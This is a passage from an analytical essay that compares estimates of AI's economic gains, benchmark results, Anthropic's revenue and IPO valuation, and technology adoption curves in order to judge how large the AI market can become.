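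Over a decade that is an 18% gain, more than fifteen times Acemoglu's 1.16%. The gap comes from higher adoption and larger time savings. Adoption of 100% instead of 23% multiplies the result by 4.3. Anthropic's method uses logarithms, in which an 80% time saving counts as 1.61, and using that instead of 0.27 multiplies the result by six. Exposure narrows the gap, because a total of 18% implies that AI speeds up tasks that account for only about 11% of all pay, well below Acemoglu's 20%. With plain percentages instead of logarithms, the annual gain would be about 0.9% instead of 1.8%.

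There are good reasons to doubt the 80%. Claude's estimates leave out the time people spend checking and fixing its work after the conversation ends, and people probably bring it the tasks where it helps most. Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. They ranked tasks by length nearly as well as the developers' own forecasts did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), but they were too high for short tasks, which makes the savings on those tasks look too big.

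In January 2026 Anthropic multiplied each saving by how often Claude had succeeded at the task, which cut the gain from 1.8 points to 1.2 for conversations in its chat app and 1.0 for the programming interface that businesses use. It then set the elasticity of substitution between the tasks within a job to 0.5, so that the tasks AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. With both corrections the gain was 0.8 points for the app and 0.6 for the interface.

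A footnote in the same publication shows how sensitive the estimate is to which tasks are counted. The 1.8-point gain includes only tasks that make up at least 0.02% of a sample of one million conversations. Counting every task with 15 or more conversations raises the gain to about 5 points a year, with the same AI, users and time savings.

The 3.5 points at the top of the range come from a 2023 estimate by Michael Chui and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. The estimate covers AI and all other automation technologies, including robots, and assumes fast adoption. It starts from the claim that these technologies together could automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time, more than three times Acemoglu's exposure figure. For generative AI alone, McKinsey estimated 0.1 to 0.6 points a year. Much of the gap between Acemoglu and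 McKinsey exists because people compare a figure for one technology with a figure for several.

| Estimate | Points a year | Main reason it differs from Acemoglu's |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 | |
| Penn Wharton | about 0.15 | Wider exposure, with gradual adoption |
| OECD | 0.4 to 0.9 | Larger saving on total costs; faster adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.07 to 1.24 (TFP) | Higher values for at least two inputs |
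| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | Universal adoption; 80% savings, in logarithms |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 0.6 to 0.8 | The same, less failures and bottlenecks |
| McKinsey | up to 3.5 | All automation technologies |

Aghion and Bunel's row shows a gain in TFP, which would be about 0.12 to 2.2 points of labor productivity with Acemoglu's allowance for extra investment. The Penn Wharton row shows a gain in GDP, which is close enough for this comparison, and the others show gains in labor productivity. The OECD's range, Anthropic's revised figure and the last two rows of the 2026 rerun all fall between about 0.4 and 0.9. This agreement is limited evidence that the range is right, because most of these estimates use the same exposure ratings and the same formula. If GPT-4 misjudged which tasks AI can help with, those estimates all share the error.

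### What a sum over tasks leaves out

Bontadini and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the task method captures AI's effect on workers' activities but misses how AI improves the production of software, research, design and marketing, which other firms then use for years. They call this an "innovation in the method of innovation". Acemoglu deliberately left it out because he thought large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years.

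They also point out that the broad exposure measure counts tasks that AI could speed up if someone wrote additional software, such as a program that grades essays against a teacher's rubric. Firms have to invest to create that software, which national accounts count as capital, so some of what the task method treats as a free improvement is the return on an investment.

Their alternative divides the economy into a sector that produces knowledge and a sector that uses it. The knowledge sector is large, with software production alone making up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines took roughly a century to reach. They estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

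They also argue, less convincingly, that AI is already visible in the statistics, because software and the research behind it accounted for half of the growth in US labor productivity from 2017 to 2024. Most of the software that firms bought in those years had little to do with AI, and ChatGPT arrived only near the end of the period. Their forecast is more convincing, but it depends on how much better AI turns out to be than an average technology, which they have to assume.

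### Can AI do the exposed work?

An exposure rating is a judgment, here made by GPT-4, about what AI could do. Since 2025, two tests have measured how AI performs on paid work.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, engineering and nursing. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compare an AI's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-4o won or tied in 12.4% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 38.8%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*, and a more expensive version reached 74.1%.

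That progress is relevant to Acemoglu's claim that AI will do no better than average people in work without a clear measure of success. Legal memos and care plans have no such measure, and experts preferred or accepted the AI's version about seven times in ten.

More recent models mostly have scores on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, gives models a web browser and a command line, and ranks them by blind comparisons with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. These scores show which model is better but not how often a model matches a professional, so the task method can't use them.

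The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average project at 28.9 hours of human work and a price of about $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI gets the client's brief and files, and human experts decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The test excludes projects that need conversations with the client, physical work or months of follow-up.

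When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The latest results from Scale Labs are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the rise comes from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that newer models get up to 24 hours per project, professional design software, a larger budget, and a second AI that criticizes drafts before submission. Employers can arrange all of that too, so this part of the improvement is also real.

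The measured success rate depends heavily on who judges the work. The center also built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models, but it overstated the success rates of two newer ones by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had asked for was crude. A human who opened the 3D file would notice. Similar errors could affect any estimate in which an AI grades how much time AI saves, including Anthropic's.

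Success rates, combined with costs, can also inform the "worth automating" step. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of them. A customer who spent the full budget every time would pay about $950 for each usable result, well above the $633 average price of a freelancer, and would have to sort the good results from the bad. In practice many projects finish under budget, and customers would learn which jobs to hand over. But a capable AI can still fail the profitability test because it isn't reliable enough. With the same budget and a 60% success rate, an AI would cost $250 per usable result.

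Neither test measures exposure directly. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can do the whole job, so it understates what AI can speed up. An AI that produces a flawed floor plan, for example, may still save an architect several hours. GDPval probably errs in the other direction, because each task comes with the necessary background already collected. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a profession.

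Epoch AI tried to get around this by testing AI on its own employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the AI has to find the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. Meeting 65% of the requirements isn't the same as saving 65% of the time, because someone has to find and fix the rest, but the result makes a saving of about half look reasonable for this kind of office work.

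### A gain in output is not a seller's revenue

The task method estimates how much more an economy can produce. With US GDP at $32.5 trillion, Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.66% is about $215 billion a year by the end of the decade. The 4.7% gain in the last row of the 2026 rerun is about $1.5 trillion.

Both figures include savings that customers would keep, so they are larger than the market for AI. Acemoglu treats the time that AI saves as a cost saving and does not subtract what the AI company charges, so his $215 billion is the pay for the work that AI replaces. In the formula, this is W × e × a, counting only the time actually saved. At the support example's price ratio of 0.17, sellers would get about $37 billion a year from Acemoglu's gain and about $260 billion from the larger one.

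| | Acemoglu's inputs | Highest 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the time AI saves | $215 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Sellers' revenue at p = 0.17 | $37 billion | $260 billion |
| Customers' saving | $178 billion | $1.3 trillion |

Acemoglu's total of $37 billion is less than Anthropic's run-rate revenue in July 2026. Anthropic sells worldwide, and its customers may be paying for experiments that save them nothing, but the total still seems too low for a decade that has only just begun. The running example's $3.2 trillion seems too high. It is twice the pay saved under the highest 2026 inputs, mostly because the example counts exposed work as replaced.

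Revenue can also grow without making people better off. Acemoglu's examples are manipulative advertising and the arms race in computer security, where attackers and defenders both pay for AI. In a deliberately speculative calculation, he shows how such spending could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. An AI company would book its share of that 2% as revenue, but a task-based estimate would rightly leave it out.

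## Checking against revenue and what valuations require

Most of the factors in the formula are judgments, but revenue is recorded in a company's accounts, so it is a good check on the rest. A forecaster can project current revenue forward, or work out how much revenue would justify the price investors pay for the company. For Anthropic, the two calculations agree only if its revenue keeps growing by about 30% a year for another decade.

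### Building up from customers

The forward calculation multiplies the number of customers by average spending and then applies a growth rate. Anthropic's filing has enough detail for this. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers paid the other $9.2 billion, or about $230 each.

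Anthropic hopes for nearly $200 billion a year in revenue by the end of the decade. It could reach that with 40,000 large customers paying $4 million each and 100 million small ones paying $400 each. That's more than three times as many large customers as today, each spending almost twice as much. Readers can argue about these assumptions more easily than about a percentage of $30 trillion.

The growth rate is the hard part. Anthropic's revenue was $197 million in the last quarter of 2024 and about $17 billion seven quarters later, an 86-fold increase. The last five of those quarters look like this:

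| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 47% | $0.7 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

(The Q4 2025 figure is the full year minus the first nine months.) Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was about the same as at the end of 2025, so one reading is that two exceptional quarters had ended. But the last column shows that the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before.

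*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters at either $82 billion or at least $193 billion. Both totals are easy to reproduce. If revenue keeps growing 47% a quarter, the total is $193 billion. If growth keeps falling to about a third of its previous rate each quarter, as it just did, the next four rates are 15%, 5%, 1.6% and 0.5%, and the total is $82 billion. If quarterly revenue instead rises by $5.4 billion each quarter, the total is about $122 billion. All three are reasonable ways to extend the same revenue figures, yet the highest total is more than twice the lowest.

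Early evidence is against the lowest path, $82 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October. On that path, fourth-quarter revenue would be $19.5 billion, or $78 billion at a yearly rate, so growth would have had to stop by November.

The reasons growth slowed matter more than the exact rate. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) listed three: OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, and some companies moved to cheaper open-source models. The shortage would end as new data centers opened. Losing share to OpenAI hurts Anthropic but leaves the market the same size. Only the third cause is bad for every seller, because it lowers the price ratio, p. The filing doesn't separate its effect from the others.

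### Who the customers are

Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $8.3 billion. They averaged $1.7 billion each, so a decision by one of them would noticeably change the total. Revenue is becoming less concentrated, though. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue. According to Damodaran, the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from under a hundred to 1,900 within a year.

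Growth also comes largely from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue rose about twelvefold over the year to the third quarter. So, if the retention figure covers all customers, those who were already paying a year ago account for roughly three-quarters of today's revenue.

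Even Anthropic's large Fortune 500 customers spend less than 0.1% of their expenses on it, which optimists take as a sign that spending has room to grow. Bajarin, quoted by Fried, said of the filing, "We are so early." The formula suggests a limit to that argument. Take a company with expenses of $10 billion a year, $3 billion of it pay. Spending 0.1% on Anthropic means $10 million. At the support example's price ratio of 0.17, the models would be doing work that used to cost $59 million, or 2% of payroll. If the company spent ten times as much, AI would be doing a fifth of the work it pays people for. That could happen, but it would mean reorganizing the company, which is much harder than a tenfold increase in a small budget line makes it sound.

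### What run-rate revenue hides

AI companies usually announce run-rate revenue because it is the largest figure they can honestly report. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. If customers used $4 billion worth of tokens in the last 28 days and subscribers paid $1.1 billion in the month, the run rate is $52 billion plus $13.2 billion, or about $65 billion.

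A fast-growing company's run rate is far above what customers have paid over the past year. Anthropic's sales in the twelve months to September came to $35.3 billion, and Sacra estimates that its run rate a month later was $80 billion. Both figures can be accurate, because the run rate is a forecast made by multiplying the last four weeks' sales by thirteen. It will be too low if usage keeps growing and too high if usage falls.

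Anthropic's contracts do little to prevent its revenue from falling. Usage-based sales were 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and most of those customers can stop whenever they like. At the end of September, customers had committed by contract to $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, or about eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. Models less than six months old accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Anthropic has to win most of its income again with every generation of models. Damodaran adds that nobody has yet seen how companies treat their AI spending in a recession.

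Sales through cloud companies distort comparisons between the labs. In September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion, though the business had not changed. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills explains that OpenAI had raised the earlier figure at investors' request to make it comparable with Anthropic's. The two companies record some cloud sales differently, as accounting rules allow. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share.

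KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of each dollar earned through them. Those sales were about half of Anthropic's revenue last year, so using OpenAI's accounting method would lower its total by only about 8%. If OpenAI also gave up 16%, its $20 billion gap would imply $125 billion of sales through partners, more than twice its total revenue. OpenAI must therefore be getting a much smaller share of what partners' customers pay than Anthropic does.

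The gross figure is better for sizing a market, since M is what customers pay rather than what any one seller keeps. The net figure is more accurate for valuing a company. Adding Anthropic's $80 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion mixes the two, so the $130 billion total is probably too low as a measure of what customers spend.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, with revenue of $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion, according to Reuters. If OpenAI's second-quarter figure needed the same 40% adjustment as its September figure, its revenue would have been $9.4 billion, still less than Anthropic's. OpenAI's run rate rose from $20 billion at the start of the year to more than $40 billion by mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The company expects $70 billion by the end of December, according to a Bloomberg report cited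 in Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026).

Some of this revenue also depends on investors' subsidies. Suppose a start-up that sells an AI coding tool raises $100 million from investors, spends $60 million of it on Claude, and earns $40 million from its own customers. Anthropic books $60 million, but the tool's users were willing to pay only $40 million. When investors stop covering the difference, Anthropic loses a third of that revenue. Such customers can also leave because Anthropic competes with them. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a contract-review product.

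Suppliers also invest in the labs. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside its public offering. Google already competes with Anthropic, sells it computing and resells Claude. The investment doesn't add to Anthropic's revenue, but it can add to Google's and Nvidia's when Anthropic spends the money on computing.

Wider counts of "AI revenue" make these overlaps worse. S&P Global (2026) expects the AI-exposed revenue of 58 companies to reach $1.354 trillion at the end of 2026, up from $468 billion three years earlier. The 2026 figure is ten times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. One company's AI revenue is often another's AI expense, and AI-exposed revenue need not come from selling AI. Comparing $1.354 trillion with a wage-based estimate therefore overstates how much of that estimate the market has already reached.

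The labs' sales give a more useful comparison. If their $130 billion replaced labor at a price ratio of 0.17, AI would be doing work worth $765 billion in wages, about 1.6% of the wage bill outside China and Russia. With an exposure of 0.4, the adoption share, a, would be about 4%. This estimate is rough because it leaves out other sellers and counts personal ChatGPT subscriptions as replacing paid work. At the price ratio in the $20 subscription example, p = 0.05, a would be about 13%. Both estimates are well below the 50% in the running example.

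### Working back from a price

The backward calculation starts with what investors pay. A buyer who wants a return of 10% a year needs the company to be worth 1.1 times as much after one year, 1.21 times after two, and 2.59 times after ten. Eventually the company matures, and its value is then some multiple, k, of its yearly profit. Profit is revenue times the margin, m. So the revenue the company needs after n years is

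R = V × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (k × m)

where V is today's value and r is the return the buyer wants.

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (August 2026), Damodaran did this calculation for Anthropic at the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion. He assumed a 10% required return and an after-tax operating margin of 30%, which he considered premium. Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. For all companies that sell AI products and services, he used a combined value of $5 trillion and a margin of 20%. They would need $5 trillion of revenue if the market matures in ten years, or more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen.

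His slides give the inputs and the answers but not the multiple. It follows from the rest:

| | Anthropic, 10 years | Anthropic, 15 years | Industry, 10 years | Industry, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Growth at 10% a year | 2.59 times | 4.18 times | 2.59 times | 4.18 times |
| Value needed at maturity | $5.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion | $13.0 trillion | $20.9 trillion |
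| Revenue needed | $1.2 trillion | $2 trillion | $5 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Profit on that revenue | $360 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Implied multiple of profit | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

A multiple of 14 is what a buyer who wants 10% would pay for a profit that the company can hand over in full and that grows by about 3% a year forever, since 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) is 14.3. That fits a company that has stopped growing quickly. (Damodaran calls Anthropic's margin after-tax but doesn't specify for the industry. If the 20% is before tax and tax takes a quarter of it, the industry's multiple is about 17.)

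Waiting five more years raises the required revenue by 61%, because the buyer's 10% annual return keeps compounding while the company pays nothing out. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends and never dilutes its owners by selling more shares. If it has to raise money to meet its computing commitments, today's buyer needs more than $1.2 trillion.

Changing one input at a time shows which matter most:

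| Anthropic at $2 trillion, ten years | Revenue needed |
|---|---|
| Damodaran's inputs | $1.2 trillion |
| Margin of 15% | $2.4 trillion |
| Required return of 15% | $1.9 trillion |
| Multiple of 25 | $0.7 trillion |
| Value today of $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

The 15% is Anthropic's adjusted third-quarter margin before tax and share-based pay, so Damodaran's 30% already assumes a much more profitable company.

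Cape Fear Advisors assessed the same price using sales multiples. In October, Alphabet traded at 8.36 times revenue and Meta at 6.66 times. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion, which would be worth $450 billion to $570 billion at those multiples. The remaining 71% to 77% of a $2 trillion price is payment for growth that hasn't happened yet. That share was 56% to 65% for Facebook's buyers in 2012, who did well, and over 90% for SpaceX's buyers in June 2026.

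If Anthropic were still worth 6.66 to 8.36 times its revenue in ten years, it would need annual revenue of $620 billion to $780 billion to earn a buyer at $2 trillion 10% a year. That is roughly half to two-thirds of Damodaran's figure. His inputs imply 4.3 times revenue at maturity, which seems more sensible for a company that has stopped growing. The newsletter's main finding doesn't depend on the choice of multiple. Assuming revenue grows at Alphabet's best ten-year pace after next year, buyers at $2 trillion would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year if next year's revenue is $82 billion, and 11.4% to 13.9% if it is $193 billion. For comparison, a US government bond paid about 5%.

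Ludovic Phalippou objects to the whole exercise in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026). He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company that only recently began selling its main product in anything like today's form. He is right about forecasts, and the table above shows how easily anyone could get the answer they wanted. The backward calculation is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't predict the future. It works out what would have to be true to justify a given price, so a buyer who finds $1.2 trillion implausible can decline to pay $2 trillion without making a forecast.

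### Whether the market is big enough

Whether $5 trillion of industry revenue is plausible depends on how large the AI market will be. Damodaran estimates the long-run market at about $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year. The fund manager Roger Montgomery summarizes Damodaran's August scenarios as ranging from a market of under $1 trillion, if AI remains a set of productivity tools in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it replaces workers broadly around the world.

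Damodaran's middle estimate of the market, $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year, is $1 trillion to $2 trillion less than the revenue needed to justify the industry's price in August. In his calculation, the revenue needed in ten years equals the value today, so a market of that size would support a combined value of the same amount. He thought $5 trillion probably understated what investors were paying. On these numbers, AI product companies as a group were overpriced by at least a quarter, although some could still be bargains.

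The $5 trillion is 10% of today's wage bill outside China and Russia, so the formula requires e × a × p to be 0.10. At p = 0.17, AI would have to do 61% of all paid work. That figure is too high because wages will grow before 2036. If they rise by 4% a year, the share falls to 41%, and new work that nobody pays for today would lower it further. Even so, justifying the August prices would take either a very large shift of the world's work to AI or a p well above the one in customer support.

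To justify its valuation, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $1.2 trillion, or 30% to 40% of the market Damodaran estimates. If its revenue reaches $200 billion in 2030, as the company hopes, it would then have to grow 35% a year for six years to reach $1.2 trillion.

After the prospectus came out, Damodaran did a full valuation of Anthropic. According to a report on the Chinese financial site JRJ, he valued it at $1.48 trillion, with revenue near $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of a little over 27%. His August formula gives nearly the same revenue, $990 billion, for that valuation at a 27% margin and a multiple of 14.4. Since the two calculations agree, the important part is the range of his 2036 revenue forecasts, from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. The best case is more than seven times the worst, and even the worst would be about two and a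 half times Anthropic's revenue in October 2026.

### What investors paid in November

In August, investors were discussing a valuation of at least $2 trillion for Anthropic, which Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, called "definitely jolting" (Fortune, 2026). By mid-October, investors at a meeting were discussing $1.5 trillion, and some were disappointed with the slower growth, according to a Reuters report that Cape Fear Advisors cites. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic sought a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

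Investors had become nervous by then. On the Thursday after the US elections of November 3, the Nasdaq fell almost 6% and the S&P 500 fell 4%. Days later, Damodaran (2026) argued in the post *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that investors were starting to treat data center builders, their suppliers and the sellers of AI products as different businesses with diverging interests.

On November 18 Anthropic nevertheless priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million of them instead of the planned 825 million. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The next day the shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97.

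*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing value below the previous night's $1.5 trillion, although the share price had risen 17%. The two figures must use different share counts. A value of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share implies about 18 billion shares, including those that employees and noteholders can still claim, while $1.3 trillion at $97 implies about 13.4 billion. On the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $1.74 trillion at the close and almost exactly $2 trillion at the opening price. Readers comparing valuations of Anthropic from different articles should first divide each by its share price to check the share count.

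Working backward, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires about $900 billion of annual revenue in ten years, and $1.74 trillion requires a little over $1 trillion. Reaching $900 billion from the third quarter's pace would take growth of about 30% a year. The offering price was therefore very close to Damodaran's estimate of fair value. But he and the buyers had read the same prospectus, so their agreement is weak evidence that either the price or the estimate is right.

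### How the skeptics' forecasts turned out

The most widely quoted doubt about AI revenue came from Sequoia Capital, whose partners would soon argue that AI's market was worth trillions. In June 2024 David Cahn, another Sequoia partner, published *AI's $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia's data center sales, which he expected to reach a yearly rate of $150 billion by the end of 2024. He doubled this because chips are only about half the cost of running a data center, and doubled it again so that the companies renting the chips could earn a 50% margin. Customers would therefore have to pay $600 billion a year to make the investment worthwhile.

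Cahn then assumed $10 billion a year of new AI revenue for each of four big technology companies and $5 billion for each of six others. Even with a few more companies added, he estimated a shortfall of about $500 billion. At the time, OpenAI's yearly revenue was around $3.4 billion.

AI revenue has grown much faster than Cahn allowed for. He assumed $70 billion across ten companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't among them, now take in $130 billion between them. That is less than a quarter of $600 billion, so a reader could still call him right. However, Cahn explained in an earlier version that his method calculates the revenue one year's chips must earn over their working lives. Spread over five years, the $600 billion is $120 billion a year, which the two labs' sales now exceed. But the industry buys new chips every year. If it bought the same quantity each year, the chips in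 use would together need to earn $600 billion a year, and it has been buying far more. Rising revenue therefore doesn't settle whether the investment will pay off, because the revenue needed has risen too.

Later estimates raised the target. In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain calculated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing, and expected it to fall $800 billion short. That November, analysts at JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require $650 billion of yearly revenue indefinitely, or about $35 a month from every iPhone user. Growing from $130 billion in October 2026 to $650 billion by late 2030 takes about 50% a year, and reaching $2 trillion means almost doubling every year. The $130 billion leaves out other sellers' AI revenue, which counts toward both targets, so the real gap is smaller.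 JPmorgan's target looks much easier to reach than it did a year ago, but Bain's still looks hard.

In August 2026 Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that "profits are currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*). Anthropic's accounts are partial evidence against this. Its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Its capital spending in the first half was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That spending is small because other companies have been building the data centers, some with borrowed or newly raised money. Slok's claim is therefore stronger for the suppliers than for Anthropic.

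Predictions recorded in advance are the best test of the low forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

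The published figures are consistent with that. Anthropic was above $65 billion in July and OpenAI was above $40 billion by the middle of August. The difference in accounting doesn't account for the forecast's error, because taking 8% off Anthropic's number still leaves the total at about $100 billion, and putting OpenAI on Anthropic's basis would make the total larger. If both companies reach the year-end levels described by people close to them, $100 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI, the superforecasters will have been too low by almost half.

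Todd found that the general public missed by about as much, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated the speed of progress. Todd was more optimistic than most, but had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI scored 94% by September. Company leaders, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic.

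This is a good reason to distrust low forecasts that assume AI is a normal technology with normal growth, but it is weaker evidence for market estimates in the trillions. Even $170 billion would be 0.6% of the $30 trillion market that Nolan described, and the forecasts that Todd scored covered only a year and a half. Anthropic's share price depends on growth of about 30% a year until 2036. That is slower than any growth the company has reported, but it has to last more than two and a half times as long as the company has been selling Claude.

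## Checking the speed of adoption against past technologies

Growth of 30% a year until 2036 would require customers to keep handing work to AI at a fast pace for a decade. Economists have measured how quickly people took up hybrid seed, electric motors, telephones and computers, which allows a comparison. In the formula, the speed of adoption determines how the adoption share, a, changes over time, and a forecaster has to estimate that share for a given year.

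### The S-shaped curve

In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary corn with hybrid corn, which gave higher yields but required buying new seed every year. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state, and in smaller districts within states. Adoption on such a curve grows slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again as it nears its limit. Three numbers describe each curve: its origin (when adoption starts), its slope (how fast adoption spreads) and its ceiling (where adoption levels off).

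Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% hybrid corn in about four years. Farmers in parts of the South started roughly a decade later, switched more slowly and levelled off at a lower share. Griliches attributed much of this difference to profit. Farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their income, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most.

Griliches (1960) found the same shape for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines. But the smooth curve can hide the effects of particular events. Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* went back to the original data and argued that the drought of 1936, which hybrid corn survived better, did a lot to convince farmers to plant it.

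The curve has a simple equation:

share in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, b is the slope and m is the year when use reaches half the ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39 ÷ b years. The table compares two technologies that start at 10%, one that takes ten years to reach 90% and one that takes thirty.

| Year | Ten-year curve | Thirty-year curve |
|---|---|---|
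| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | 32% |
| 15 | 99% | 50% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 90% |

The fast technology reaches half its market in year 5 and the slow one in year 15. For an investor who wants 10% a year, delaying all of a market's revenue by ten years cuts its present value by about 60%, since 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ is about 0.39.

Stretching the adoption curve from ten years to thirty reduces the market's present value by 46%, somewhat less than the 60% loss above. Suppose the market is worth $1 trillion a year at its ceiling and stays there forever. It would be worth $10 trillion today if every customer had already bought, about $6.7 trillion on the ten-year curve and about $3.6 trillion on the thirty-year curve. The loss is smaller than 60% because both curves start at 10% adoption and the early revenue arrives at nearly the same time.

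The slope also limits growth. On the thirty-year curve, sales never grow by more than about 16% a year, even at the start. Growth of 30% a year for ten years is nearly a 14-fold rise. If prices, market shares and the ceiling stay the same, that requires adoption to go from 10% to 90% in less than 17 years and the market to start below about 7% of its ceiling. So the more of its market AI has already reached, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's share price.

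The revenue of the two biggest labs implied an adoption share of about 4% or 13%, depending on the price ratio. Starting from 4%, a 14-fold rise in sales over ten years would require an adoption curve of about 13 years. Starting from 13%, that rise is impossible unless AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, because full adoption would otherwise bring less than eight times today's sales.

### How long earlier technologies took

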